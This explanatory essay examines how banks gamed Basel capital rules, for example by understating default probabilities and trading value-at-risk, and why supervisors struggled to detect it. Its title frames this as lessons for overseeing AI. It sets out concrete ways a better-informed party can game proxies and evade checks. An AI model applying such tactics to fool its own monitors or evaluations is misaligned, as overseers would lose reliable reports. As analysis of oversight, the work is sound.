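# Regulators overseeing better-informed firms: how supervisory models are gamed, and what this suggests for overseeing AI

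## Why regulators rely on what firms tell them

A regulator writes the rules that firms in an industry must follow, and a supervisor examines individual firms under those rules. One body often does both. In banking, health insurance, car making and many other industries, the rules depend on quantities that nobody outside the firm can observe directly, so regulators and supervisors use proxies, which are things that can be recorded in place of the quantity that matters. A bank supervisor wants to know whether a bank would survive a bad year that has not happened, so it relies on the risk that the bank reports. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, pays private insurers more for sicker patients and measures sickness by the diagnoses on file. Test results are the proxy for a car's exhaust emissions on the road and for an AI system's conduct once people use it.

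The firm usually knows more than the regulator about the gap between the proxy and what it stands for, which the regulator cannot easily observe. Economists call this information asymmetry. Where money depends on the proxy, a firm can use its advantage to improve the number without improving what the rule is meant to secure. This is gaming, and it may be lawful or unlawful.

### What the firm knows

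A firm can have an advantage over its regulator in three ways, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. First, the firm knows its own business better. A loan officer may hear that a borrower's largest customer is about to leave before any balance sheet shows it. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) discusses this kind of "soft" information, which bears on the quality of a loan but which an outsider cannot verify. A bank that saves money by reporting low risk has less reason to include bad soft information in its estimates, and the complexity of its models makes the omission very hard to detect.

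The firm also knows the rules, sometimes better than the officials who apply them, because the rules are public and large firms pay specialists to study them. These rules can be long. Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, counted 30 pages in the first international accord on bank capital and 616 in the third, which he estimated requires more than 200,000 separate risk weights. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta cites his figures in a discussion of regulatory complexity.

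Firms also learn how their supervisor works. Through years of ordinary contact, they find out how many examiners will come, which figures the examiners compare, how large a discrepancy must be before anyone asks about it, and whether an awkward finding leads to any action. This gives firms a fair idea of their chances of getting away with something, and they keep that advantage even when the supervisor demands more data about their loans.

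### Bank capital and the Basel accords

Bank capital rules are the oldest and best-studied case of regulation that relies on the regulated firm's own estimates. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners. Suppose a bank has €100 of loans, funded by €92 of deposits and other debt and €8 from shareholders. If €5 of the loans go bad, the shareholders absorb the whole loss. If €12 go bad, the shareholders lose their entire €8 and someone else has to cover the remaining €4.

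When a bank cannot cover its losses, the state often does, through deposit insurance or a rescue. Behn and colleagues explain that these safety nets prevent needless runs on banks but also tempt banks to take more risk, with less of their owners' money, than is good for everyone else. A capital requirement sets a minimum for the owners' share of a bank's funding, so that those who gain from the risk also bear the first losses.

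Regulators calculate a bank's capital as the value of what it owns minus the value of what it owes, and use it as a proxy for how solvent the bank is. The economist Edward Kane (2013) objected that this calculation looks simple and reliable but is neither, because accounting principles leave so much room for variation.

The Basel Committee, a forum of central banks and supervisors from the main financial centres, tied the minimum capital a bank must hold roughly to the risk of its assets. A flat share of all assets would have treated a government bond like a loan to a speculative builder. The committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), now known as Basel I, sorted assets into five risk weights, 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100%, and set minimum capital at 8% of the weighted total, which is called the bank's risk-weighted assets. A €100 loan to a company,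 weighted at 100%, needed €8 of capital. A €100 home mortgage, weighted at 50%, needed €4. A bond from the government of a rich country could be weighted at zero and need none. The committee admitted to "broad-brush judgements" and warned that capital ratios looked at in isolation might mislead.

Basel I's risk categories were so broad that a loan to a sound multinational and a loan to a struggling hotel chain both carried the full risk weight. Because the hotel loan paid more interest, a bank looking for the best return on its capital had a reason to keep it and shed the loan to the multinational. Behn and colleagues compare Basel I to a flat tax and its successor, under which the charge rises with each asset's risk, to a tax on polluters.

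That successor, Basel II, appeared in June 2004. Setting capital by risk requires a risk estimate for every loan, and the banks already made such estimates. According to the Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee*, a 1996 amendment had for the first time let banks use their own models to set capital against trading losses. Basel II extended the idea to lending, and added closer supervisory review and fuller public disclosure. A bank could stay on a standardised approach, with risk weights from the regulator's tables and outside credit ratings, or apply to use the internal ratings-based approach. Under the internal approach, the bank estimates each borrower's probability of default within a year and enters that estimate into a formula that produces the risk weight. Supervisors had to approve the models, and many banks came to have more than 100 of them, with thousands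 of parameters.

Basel II made capital requirements more precise by basing each bank's requirement partly on the bank's private knowledge. Kashyap, Rajan and Stein had written in 2008, in a passage that Behn and colleagues quote, that such a system works well only if the bank's model gives accurate estimates that are not easy to manipulate. Others had argued that a coarse rule may work better than a refined one where enforcement is weak.

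American regulators had some warning from a trial run described in *Basel II* (Kane 2006), in which 26 US bank holding companies calculated how much capital the most advanced version of the new rules would require them to hold. If they had held only that much, 17 would have been undercapitalised under the existing US leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets and ignores risk weights. It looked to Kane as if the banks' quantitative staff had used the exercise to show their superiors how far the rules would let them cut capital, and had forgotten that regulators would also see the results.

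### Why good measures go bad

A bank's default estimates may have been reliable enough before they were used to set its capital requirements, but two arguments from 1970s monetary economics explain why they might not stay reliable afterwards.

Central banks had tried to guide policy using statistical relationships involving the money supply, but the relationships had broken down. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." In a recollection that a blog reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), he calls this a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

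Robert Lucas, an American economist, supplied the analysis a year later. The argument of Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, is by his own description a single syllogism. An econometric model consists of people's decision rules. People choose those rules in the light of the circumstances they expect to face, and policy is among the circumstances. Therefore "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". In symbols, forecasters had described next year's economy as

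y(t+1) = F( y(t), x(t), θ, e(t) ),

where y is the state of the economy, x the policy, e random shocks, and θ a set of numbers, estimated from past data, that describe how people behave. They then varied x and held θ still. Lucas replaced θ with θ(λ), where λ describes the policy rule in force: change the rule and the behaviour changes with it. One of his examples is an income tax surcharge that everyone knows to be temporary. People spend a larger share of what remains after tax, since they expect the tax to lapse, and a model fitted to their earlier habits gets the forecast wrong.

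The argument applies fairly well to banks. A bank estimated the relation between its predicted default rates and the defaults that followed when it used predictions only to choose and price loans. Once a low prediction also reduces the capital it must hold, the bank has a reason to choose its data, its models and even its borrowers differently, which changes that relation. This can happen without anyone lying. Goodhart's word "collapse" is probably too strong, because the measure can remain useful. Estimates that are all a third too low can still rank borrowers correctly, although they will make the capital requirement too low.

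Kane also considered how quickly each side responds. He described regulation as a Hegelian dialectic in which a rule is the thesis, avoidance and lobbying are the antithesis, and re-regulation is the synthesis, which then provokes new avoidance. In *Loose Ends in Capital Regulation*, Kane (2011) describes avoidance as starting at once and re-regulation as arriving after a long delay, often under the pressure of a crisis. Kane (1981) had already suggested a reason in *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*. He assumed that bank managers adapt more efficiently than managers of regulatory agencies, so that when technology and markets change faster, firms respond sooner and regulators later.

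The history of the Basel accords fits this pattern well. Oxford Law Blogs (2017) describes capital rules and their avoidance as evolving almost in lockstep, with new rules prompting new ways around them, which in turn prompt more rules. But the dialectic does not predict how long a round will last, or whether the public ends it better protected than before. Kane did not think all avoidance was harmful. In *Regulatory Policy for a Changing Financial Services Industry*, he argued that firms' freedom to relabel products and switch regulators protects them and their customers from overregulation.

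### When misreporting pays

The same chapter by Kane states a condition for rules that keep firms out of a market: such a rule succeeds only if getting round it costs more than the extra profit it would bring. Misreporting differs in that the cost is uncertain and comes later. With those two changes, the simplest model has a firm under-report its risk when

S > p × L / (1 + r)^T.

S is what the firm saves today, p is the chance that the supervisor detects the misreport, L is the penalty if it does, T is the number of years until the penalty is due, and r is the firm's annual discount rate.

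Suppose a bank has €10 billion of company loans whose average risk weight, honestly estimated, is 60%. Its risk-weighted assets are €6 billion and, at 8%, it needs €480 million of capital. By understating default risk, it brings the average weight down to 50%, and the requirement falls to €400 million. The bank must still fund the loans, so it replaces €80 million of shareholders' money with borrowed money. If shareholders' money costs 10 percentage points a year more than borrowed money, the bank saves €8 million a year.

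Suppose the chance of detection is 10%, the penalty is €60 million, the delay is three years and the discount rate is 8%. The penalty is then worth €47.6 million today, and a 10% chance of it has an expected cost of €4.8 million, so the bank under-reports. Cutting the delay to one year raises the expected cost to only €5.6 million, which is still not enough to deter the bank. Keeping the three-year delay but doubling the chance of detection to 20% raises it to €9.5 million, which makes honest reporting cheaper. If the supervisor finds the error but only tells the bank to use the right figures from then on, L is close to zero and no realistic chance of detection will deter anyone.

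The model leaves out a good deal. It holds p fixed, but a small understatement is harder to tell from ordinary estimation error than a large one, so a careful firm would understate many numbers slightly. It also treats the firm as one person, although the manager who collects a bonus on this year's savings may have left by the time the shareholders pay the fine. Most importantly, it assumes that somebody in the firm knows the true figure and decides to report another.

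### Error, optimisation, arbitrage and fraud

Firms often give supervisors misleading figures without anyone deciding to deceive them. Suppose a bank reports a default probability of 0.7% for a group of borrowers whose true figure is 1%. This is an honest mistake if its analysts happened to use data from unusually good years. It is lawful optimisation if the rules allow several estimation methods and the bank openly chose the one that gave the lowest result. It is fraud only if someone knew the figure was false, or hid facts that would have shown it, in order to deceive the supervisor. In regulatory arbitrage, the bank keeps the same estimate but restructures the business so that a lighter rule applies. For example, it might sell the loans to a company it set up for the purpose and promise to cover the losses, so that it still bears the risk.

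Whether the estimate is optimisation or fraud therefore depends on what people in the firm knew and intended, but the returns show a supervisor 0.7% either way. Later defaults are only a limited check on the estimate. If the true rate is 1%, 1,000 such borrowers produce ten defaults in an average year. But if the true rate is 0.7%, there would still be ten or more defaults in about one year in six, even if borrowers defaulted independently. In practice, defaults cluster in recessions, which the bank can then blame for a bad year.

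The rules also give banks discretion over how they report, which makes it harder to distinguish misreporting from legitimate choice. Kane remarked of Basel II that savvy regulators expect most banks to use "legitimate reporting options" to understate their exposure somewhat. For example, a bank can build ten defensible models and submit the one that makes it look safest without making a false statement about any of them.

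Behn and colleagues studied German loans after Basel II took effect there in 2007 and found that banks underestimated defaults, and by more at banks with greater need to save capital. Yet the banks charged higher interest on these loans than on loans still under the standardised approach, which suggests that they understood the risk and makes honest error a poor explanation. However, the banks did not lower their risk estimates for existing customers when those customers' loans moved under the new rules; the underestimation was worse among loans made after the reform. Behn and colleagues think the most natural conclusion is that banks "optimised" their capital requirements, but they concede that other readings are possible. Such evidence may justify asking the banks for more capital, but a supervisor would need the discarded models, the internal emails, or a witness to accuse anyone of fraud.

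## How banks lowered the credit risk their own models reported

Under the internal ratings-based approach (IRB), a bank can hold less capital against a loan if it estimates a lower probability of default. The Basel Committee's formula determines how much less.

### From a default estimate to a capital requirement

The Basel Committee's *IRB approach* lists four inputs for a company loan. Probability of default (PD) is the chance that the borrower defaults within a year. Loss given default (LGD) is the share of the debt that the bank expects to lose in a default, after recovering what it can. Exposure at default (EAD) is the amount the borrower will owe when it defaults, and M is the loan's remaining maturity in years. Under the foundation version of IRB, the bank estimates only PD, and the regulator supplies standard values for the other inputs. The advanced version lets the bank estimate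 those too.

Capital is meant for unexpected losses, which are the losses beyond those of an average year. The formula therefore works out how many borrowers like this one would default in a very bad year. It treats each borrower's fortunes as partly its own and partly those of the whole economy. The first step sets the economy's share, called the correlation R:

f = (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) / (1 − e^(−50))

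R = 0.12 × f + 0.24 × (1 − f)

R is close to 24% for the safest borrowers and falls towards 12% for the riskiest, on the view that strong companies mostly fail when everyone is in trouble, while weak ones often fail for reasons of their own. The second step gives q, the default rate in a year so bad that only one year in 1,000 is worse:

q = N( (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) )

N is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability, and G is its inverse. The third step subtracts the ordinary default rate, since the bank should cover ordinary losses by other means. It then multiplies by the share lost and adjusts for maturity, because a longer loan has more time to deteriorate:

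K = LGD × (q − PD) × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b), with b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

RWA = 12.5 × K × EAD

K is the capital required for each euro of exposure. The 12.5 is 1 divided by 8%, so a bank that must hold capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted assets (RWA) holds K × EAD.

For example, a bank might have a €100 million loan to a large company, with an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years, and estimate the PD at either 1% or 0.5%.

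| | PD 1% | PD 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation R | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Default rate in the bad year, q | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Maturity adjustment | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Risk weight | 92.3% | 69.6% |
| RWA | €92.3 million | €69.6 million |
| Capital at 8% | €7.39 million | €5.57 million |

These risk weights match the 92.32% and 69.61% in the committee's table, *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019). Halving its PD estimate reduces the capital the bank needs by €1.82 million, or about a quarter, for the same loan to the same borrower.

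The risk weight rises steeply with PD at first and then flattens. Based on the committee's table, a bank could save roughly €0.8 million of capital on this loan by cutting the PD from 5% to 4%, from 1% to 0.75%, or from 0.10% to 0.05%, even though the last cut is a twentieth the size of the first.

It would also be very hard to detect, because defaults are rare at this level. Even with 1,000 such borrowers, a supervisor would need more than a decade of records to tell the two PDs apart with reasonable confidence. The Basel Committee now requires banks to enter a PD of at least 0.05% for a company.

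However, the advantage of understating risk on the safest loans depends on whether the understatement is measured in percentage points or as a proportion of the PD. Halving a PD of 0.10% saves the bank €0.80 million, less than half of what it saves by halving a PD of 1%. Safe loans are the better target only if whether supervisors notice an error depends more on its size in percentage points than on its proportion. This is an assumption, though it seems plausible where defaults are rare.

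### The same German firms under two sets of rules

A low probability of default (PD) may be correct, so researchers can tell whether banks understated risk only by comparing their PDs with the defaults that followed or with a second estimate from someone who had nothing to gain. Behn and colleagues could do both when they studied the introduction of Basel II in Germany.

Of the 1,603 German banks in the data, 45 chose the internal ratings-based approach (IRB). Each gave the supervisor a plan that divided its loans into portfolios and set a timetable of up to five years for moving them to IRB. A portfolio could move only after supervisors had approved its models. Because supervisors reviewed the models one by one, the same bank had some loans whose estimated probabilities of default (PDs) determined its capital requirement and others, still on the standardised approach, whose PDs did not.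 The banks reported PDs for both.

Suppose a manufacturer borrows from two of these banks. The first already uses IRB for the portfolio that contains its loan, while the second is still waiting for approval to do so. Both banks estimate the chance that the manufacturer will default in the next year. The correct estimate is the same for both, because German loan contracts commonly treat a default on one loan as a default on all. But a lower estimate reduces required capital only at the first bank. Behn and colleagues compared such estimates for the same firm in the same year, from 2008 to 2012, and allowed for lasting and yearly differences between banks.

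They found that banks' estimates of the probability of default (PD) were 22 to 29% lower where the estimates affected capital requirements. At the median PD of 0.38%, correcting a gap of that size would raise the capital required for €100 of unsecured lending from €5.19 to between €5.85 and €6.09.

Banks had a motive to first move the portfolios that made them look best, but they could not pick out individual loans or take a portfolio back, and supervisors would approve a model only after the bank had used it for three years. Supervisors also held back the weaker models. The approved models were better at telling future defaulters from other borrowers, so their PDs should, if anything, have been more accurate.

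Actual defaults show that the banks underestimated risk on IRB loans and overestimated it on loans still under the standardised approach. The average PD on IRB loans was 1.8%, but 2.6% of the borrowers defaulted. On the standardised loans, the same banks predicted that 2.6% of borrowers would default, and 2.2% did. Caution on the standardised loans therefore explains part of the gap between the two sets of estimates, but the IRB estimates were also too low in each of the five years. Those years included both a recession and a recovery, so bad luck in 2008 and 2009 cannot be the whole explanation.

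Behn and colleagues then asked how much capital the banks would have needed for the unsecured part of their IRB loans if the formula had used actual default rates. They sorted the loans by reported PD into four groups, each with the same number of loans.

| Reported PD | Actual defaults as a multiple of predicted | Capital per €100, reported PD | Capital per €100, actual defaults | Extra capital needed |
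|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | about 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 | €24.4 billion |
| 0.1 to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 | €5.7 billion |
| 0.4 to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 | €3.4 billion |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 | €1.2 billion |

The total is €34.7 billion, equal to 76% of the €45.6 billion that the reported PDs implied. Most of it comes from the loans that the banks rated safest, where the estimates were furthest off, the curve is steepest and the banks had lent the most money.

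Random mistakes in the PDs may explain some of the ninefold error in the first row. Sorting loans by reported PD puts many of the underestimates into the lowest group, so defaults there would exceed predictions even at an honest bank. But sorting would also put many of the overestimates into the highest group, and defaults exceeded predictions there too. Random mistakes therefore cannot easily explain why the PDs were too low in all four groups.

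The understatement was also larger at banks with more to gain from it. For the same firm in the same year, a bank whose capital ratio was one percentage point lower reported a PD about 2% lower. Banks that earned more of their income from lending also reported lower PDs. But larger IRB banks, which might be expected to have the best specialists, understated PDs somewhat less. Behn and colleagues suggest that these banks may have had other ways to reduce their risk weights.

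The main evidence that the banks knew about the risk is that they charged higher interest on IRB loans, an average of 8.8% against 7.9% for loans under the standardised approach. When the same firm borrowed under both, it paid between one and two percentage points more on the IRB loan. The credit register does not record interest rates, so Behn and colleagues inferred them from repayment patterns and firms' total interest payments. The comparison within firms uses only 1,677 observations.

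A firm's true PD also cannot explain why one bank charges it more than another, because the firm is equally likely to default whichever bank it owes. The bank that charged more may have thought the firm was riskier than the bank's own report implied, or it may have expected to recover less after a default. Final loss rates were indeed 0.64 to 0.78 percentage points higher in the IRB portfolios. The interest rates are therefore stronger evidence that the banks knew these loans were risky than that they knew a particular PD was wrong.

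### How PDs could be too low without falsification

The error in the banks' PDs was concentrated in new lending. The banks did not lower the PDs of existing borrowers when their loans moved to IRB, a change that a supervisor could easily have spotted by comparing the old and new figures. Behn and colleagues compared IRB loans made in the 12 months after the 2007 reform with those made in the 12 months before it. By 2009, PDs understated actual defaults by 0.8 percentage points more on the newer loans than on the older ones, and in 2010 by about one point more. The date made no significant difference for loans under the standardised approach.

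Banks could lower their reported credit risk in several ways without anyone entering a figure they knew to be false. The approved model was fixed, but some of its inputs, such as the quality of a firm's management, were matters of judgement. A loan officer could leave out unfavourable soft information about a new customer, and there would be no earlier rating to compare the new one with.

Competition between banks can have a similar effect. Suppose that three banks assess a company whose true PD is 1%, and that their models, without any manipulation, estimate it at 0.6%, 1% and 1.4%, which is right on average. The bank with the lowest estimate needs the least capital for the loan, so it can offer the best terms and wins the business, and the credit register shows 0.6%. Economists call this the winner's curse. Behn and colleagues also found that banks that adopted IRB increased their lending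 by about 9% relative to other banks, and most of all to firms with low PDs, which fits this explanation. The researchers accept that the winner's curse may have played a part, but think the higher interest rates show that the banks were aware of the problem.

A bank could also favour a model that understated PDs for safe borrowers and overstated them for risky ones. Supervisors usually compared a model's average PD with the average default rate of the whole portfolio, and this model would pass that check. It would still save capital, because required capital rises faster with PD for safe borrowers than for risky ones. This cannot fully explain the German results, since those PDs were also too low on average.

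The mismatch between risk weights and losses was greater under the advanced version of IRB, which lets banks set more of the inputs. This is evidence against another explanation for the mismatch, that the rules made the models worse by keeping banks from updating approved models when they wanted to. If that were the cause, the mismatch should have been smaller at banks with more freedom.

Supervisors had approved all of these models, but they had hundreds to examine, usually one at a time, with few defaults in each, and they did not see the interest rates. Behn and colleagues could look at every bank's loans together and after the fact. The European Central Bank attempted something closer to this when it began a joint review of banks' models in 2017.

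### Evidence from other countries

Germany might be unusual, and its 45 IRB banks are a small group. Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, followed 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010. They had no data on individual loans, so they used each bank's RWA as a share of its total assets. After a bank received approval for IRB, this share fell by 2.9 percentage points, from an average of 51.5% to 48.6%. For the average bank, this raised the reported capital ratio from 10.57% to 11.21% without any new capital.

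The fall could have innocent causes. Banks may have moved into safer assets, their models may have identified safe loans that Basel I had treated too harshly, or the models may have been wrong by accident. When Mariathasan and Merrouche controlled for the mix of company loans, mortgages and liquid assets, only 148 annual observations remained and the average fall was no longer statistically significant. A change in assets could therefore explain much of the fall at the typical bank. But the fall remained among weakly capitalised banks, which had the most to gain from reporting lower risk.

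It was also smaller in countries with stricter external auditing and larger where one supervisor oversaw many IRB banks. Mariathasan and Merrouche take this as a sign of deliberate understatement, because they doubt that a supervisor could know enough about a bank's business to correct its honest mistakes. That inference seems too quick, because a supervisor who sees several banks' models can notice that one differs from the rest without knowing the borrowers better than the bank does. Strong supervision would therefore reduce honest errors as well as deliberate ones.

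Their evidence on failing banks is more troubling. As banks approached a rescue, forced merger or bankruptcy, RWA as a share of assets rose at banks not yet on IRB, as it should, but not at banks already on IRB. In a shorter account of the work, Mariathasan and Merrouche add that this ratio was even lower before failure at weakly capitalised IRB banks, although the difference was not statistically significant.

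A bank's total RWA depends on both its assets and how it rates their risk. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, controlled for differences in assets by comparing banks that had lent to the same borrower through the same loan. In the United States, groups of banks often share a large loan, and those preparing for or using Basel II had to report their risk estimates to regulators every quarter. Plosser and Santos had reports from 15 banks on 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013. For each loan, they measured how far each bank's PD was from the median PD of the banks reporting on it.

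The differences did not cancel out over a bank's many loans, as random differences roughly would. One bank's PDs were on average 25% below the median and another's were 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report less risk. A Tier 1 capital ratio (the main regulatory ratio of owners' capital to RWA) that was one percentage point lower went with PDs 0.07 percentage points lower. The arithmetic alone would produce the opposite pattern, because low PDs reduce RWA and so raise the ratio.

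Plosser and Santos followed each bank over time and found that it reported less risk when it had less capital, so lasting differences in optimism between banks can't explain the link. The link was stronger for large loans, where understating risk saves more, and for privately owned borrowers, about whom there is less public information to check the bank's estimates against. The default probabilities reported by banks with little capital also explained less of the interest they charged, as one would expect if these banks set prices using information that they left out of their reports.

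The American and German results appear to conflict on one point. Plosser and Santos found the link with capital strongest for risky borrowers, whereas the German banks' errors were largest for the safest. This may be partly because the two studies measure different things. Plosser and Santos measure differences in percentage points, and a PD of 3% has more room to fall than one of 0.1%. They also compare each bank's estimate with the median of other banks' estimates, so if all the banks in a loan understated a safe borrower's PD by the same amount, none would appear biased. Their results show which banks reported less risk than their peers and when, but checking whether the peers' estimates were accurate would require data on defaults.

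The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) made a similar comparison but did not study motives. It compared 32 large international banks' risk estimates for the same governments, banks and companies. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but disagreed on how risky they were. The differences were large enough to move some outliers' capital ratios by as much as two percentage points in either direction from a 10% benchmark, so banks with identical loans and capital could report 8% and 12%. Most banks fell within a narrower range.

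Agreement on the ranking of borrowers suggests that the models captured real differences in risk, but the capital requirement depends on the level of each estimated probability of default. The committee thought scarce data might explain part of the disagreement about levels, since few of these borrowers ever default. Estimates varied least for companies and most for governments.

### The industry's reply

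Banks and their associations argued that most of the variation in risk weights was legitimate and that nobody had shown the rest to be deliberate.

The first part of this is well supported. The Basel Committee itself attributed most of the variation in banks' average risk weights to differences in what they owned. Europe Economics' *The Uses (and Abuses) of Modelling Adjustments* (2016), which the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME) commissioned, puts the share at up to three quarters. It also cites a 2014 review by the Institute of International Finance (IIF), a global association of banks, which pointed to differences in how banks manage their loans. Two banks may pursue the same bankrupt customer in different ways and recover different amounts, so their LGDs ought to differ.

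These are fair objections to comparisons of whole banks, and they weaken the results of Mariathasan and Merrouche. They do not explain the German and American results, which concern the probability of default (PD). A bank's skill at recovering debts does not affect whether a borrower defaults, and differences in assets cannot explain why estimates differ for the same firm in the same year.

For the second part, Europe Economics collected data on the changes that banks had made to their models. If banks were gaming the rules, those that were short of capital or found it expensive to raise should have made more changes that reduced their RWA. Europe Economics found no such links and concluded that gaming could not be common practice, but acknowledged that its analysis "does not disprove" that a bank might do it.

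This result can be reconciled with the German evidence, because the German banks understated risk on new loans, using models that supervisors had already accepted. A bank can choose a favourable model at the start, leave bad news out of its inputs, or win borrowers whose risk its model underestimates, and none of these would appear as a later change to the model. Europe Economics was testing for such changes, which the German banks seem largely to have avoided.

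The American evidence is harder for the industry to answer, because Plosser and Santos found that a bank's PDs moved with its own capital ratio over time. Even so, a bank could have produced this pattern by changing a model's inputs without changing the model. The absence of a link in the AFME data is useful evidence against frequent, opportunistic redesign of models, but it does not support the broader conclusion that banks rarely understated risk.

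In response to the Basel Committee's proposals, the IIF (2016), representing the industry, offered greater use of data pooled across banks and stricter standards for modelling company loans. It objected to an output floor, which would limit how far internal models could reduce a bank's capital requirement. Pooled data would help a bank that has seen too few defaults to estimate probabilities of default from its own records, and would make it harder to base a model on an unusually good run of years. But pooled default data contain no soft information about particular customers, and each bank would still decide whether to include such information in its estimates.

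## How trading desks reported less market risk than they ran

Supervisors may need years of defaults to check a bank's estimate of credit risk. They can check its estimate of trading risk much sooner, because a desk that trades bonds, shares, currencies and derivatives makes or loses money every day. The Basel rules penalise banks whose daily trading losses exceed their own risk estimates too often. Even so, banks that were short of capital seem to have reported less trading risk than they ran, especially during the financial crisis.

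### How value-at-risk becomes a capital charge

A bank measures its trading risk by value-at-risk (VaR), the loss it expects to exceed on only a small share of days. A bank with a one-day VaR of €20 million at the 99% level expects to lose more than that on one trading day in 100. A day with a loss larger than the bank's VaR is called an exception.

The simplest method assumes that gains and losses follow a normal distribution. The 99% VaR is then 2.33 times the volatility, which is the standard deviation of daily results. In historical simulation, the bank applies each past day's price movements to its current portfolio and ranks the outcomes. With 250 days of history, VaR is roughly the third-worst loss. In Monte Carlo simulation, the bank estimates how much each price varies and how prices move together, then draws thousands of random scenarios from those estimates.

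The bank chooses the method and many of its inputs. The rules require at least one year of price history, and if that year was calm, a bank that looks further back will usually find more risk. The bank also has to assume how closely its positions move together. With normally distributed returns, two positions with a VaR of €10 million each have a combined VaR of €20 million if they always fall together, but only about €14 million if their movements are unrelated.

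Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, set out how VaR determined capital under the Basel Committee's guidelines. The charge covers a ten-day loss, which banks typically calculate by multiplying one-day VaR by √10. Then

capital = max( yesterday's VaR, k × average VaR over the past 60 days ).

The multiplier k depends on backtesting, in which the supervisor counts the bank's exceptions over the past year.

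| Exceptions in a year | Zone | Multiplier k | Supervisor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3 | No special scrutiny |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | Between 3 and 4, rising with each exception | The bank must show that its model is sound |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 | The supervisor may withdraw permission to use the model |

Suppose a bank has a €1 billion portfolio whose true daily volatility is 1%, and its modellers could defend a figure of 0.8%.

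| | Volatility 1% | Volatility 0.8% |
|---|---|---|
| One-day VaR | €23.3 million | €18.6 million |
| Ten-day VaR | €73.7 million | €58.9 million |
| Capital with k = 3 | €221 million | €177 million |
| Exceptions expected in 250 days | 2.5 | 7.8 |

The lower figure saves €44 million of capital, but the bank can expect about eight exceptions a year. At that number, the Basel schedule sets the multiplier k at 3.75, which raises the charge to €221 million, the same charge an honest bank would have faced from the start. The higher multiplier therefore ends the saving but doesn't recover what the bank has already gained, so the main deterrent is the extra scrutiny.

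Backtesting also produces errors in both directions. If exceptions occur independently, the bank that understates its volatility will still have four or fewer exceptions, and stay in the green zone, about one year in nine. An honest bank will have five or more about as often.

### What happened after banks lost capital

Begley and colleagues collected 497 quarterly observations of the VaR and exceptions that 16 large American, Canadian and European commercial banks published between 2002 and 2013. A correct 99% VaR model should produce about 0.63 exceptions per quarter, and the banks averaged 0.54.

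Exceptions varied widely around that average. From 2002 to 2006, the banks had only 0.09 exceptions a quarter, so they were reporting considerably more risk than their results justified. Begley and colleagues suggest that banks may have been this cautious partly because they wanted to stay in the green zone. The figure rose to 1.52 from 2007 to 2009 and fell back to 0.15 afterwards.

To test whether a shortage of capital mattered, the researchers compared each bank's exceptions with its own usual number and with those of other banks in the same quarter. A bank that started a quarter with equity one standard deviation lower, as a share of its assets, had 1.17 more exceptions that quarter. They estimate that such a bank understated its VaR by about 20%, as in the example above.

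Exceptions are useful here because they do not depend on how much risk a bank takes. If a bank doubles all its positions, its likely losses double, but so does the VaR from an accurate model, so losses still exceed VaR on one day in 100. Weak banks may well gamble more, but that alone would raise both their likely losses and their VaR. Extra exceptions show that the bank reported too little risk for the portfolio it held.

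The exceptions do not show why reported risk was too low. Begley and colleagues' comparisons account for market-wide shocks and lasting differences in skill, but some banks may have been unusually unprepared for the crisis, so that the same unexpected losses reduced their capital and exceeded their models' estimates. The link between equity and exceptions was strongest when the banking system was under the greatest strain. In the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, a fall of one standard deviation in equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions. Capital was hardest to raise then, which would have made under-reporting more tempting, but models were also at their least reliable.

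Begley and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by comparing banks near the boundary between the green and yellow zones. A bank with three exceptions in the past three quarters can expect to finish the year with four and stay green, so it has reason to be careful. A bank with four can expect to end up in the yellow zone and has less to lose from another exception. If the two groups' models are similar in quality, a sudden jump in later exceptions between banks with three and banks with four would point to incentives.

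Exceptions did jump at the boundary. Banks heading for the green zone averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter, while those heading for the yellow zone averaged 2.38. Among banks with two to seven recent exceptions, the averages were 0.50 and 2.48. However, the yellow group had only 24 observations. Bad models also tend to stay bad for a while, which may explain part of the jump. There are signs of this within the green group, where banks with two or three recent exceptions had more in the next quarter than banks with none or one, even though they were closer to the penalty and had more reason to avoid it. The evidence for the equity result is therefore stronger than the evidence for the jump at the boundary.

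### The modelling choices of weaker banks

In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova looked for the modelling choices that lowered VaR. They read the reports of 17 large banks from 2002 to 2019 and recorded three features of each bank's model.

| Stricter choice | Reported VaR compared with the alternative |
|---|---|
| Monte Carlo simulation | 10% higher |
| Scaling up a one-day VaR instead of modelling ten days directly | 13% higher |
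| More than one year of price history | 50% higher |

On average, banks with low equity were 30% less likely to make the stricter choices. None of the three features meaningfully affected whether a bank incurred a higher multiplier, so banks were seldom penalized for the looser choices. In normal times, banks had so few exceptions that they could report somewhat less risk and stay in the green zone.

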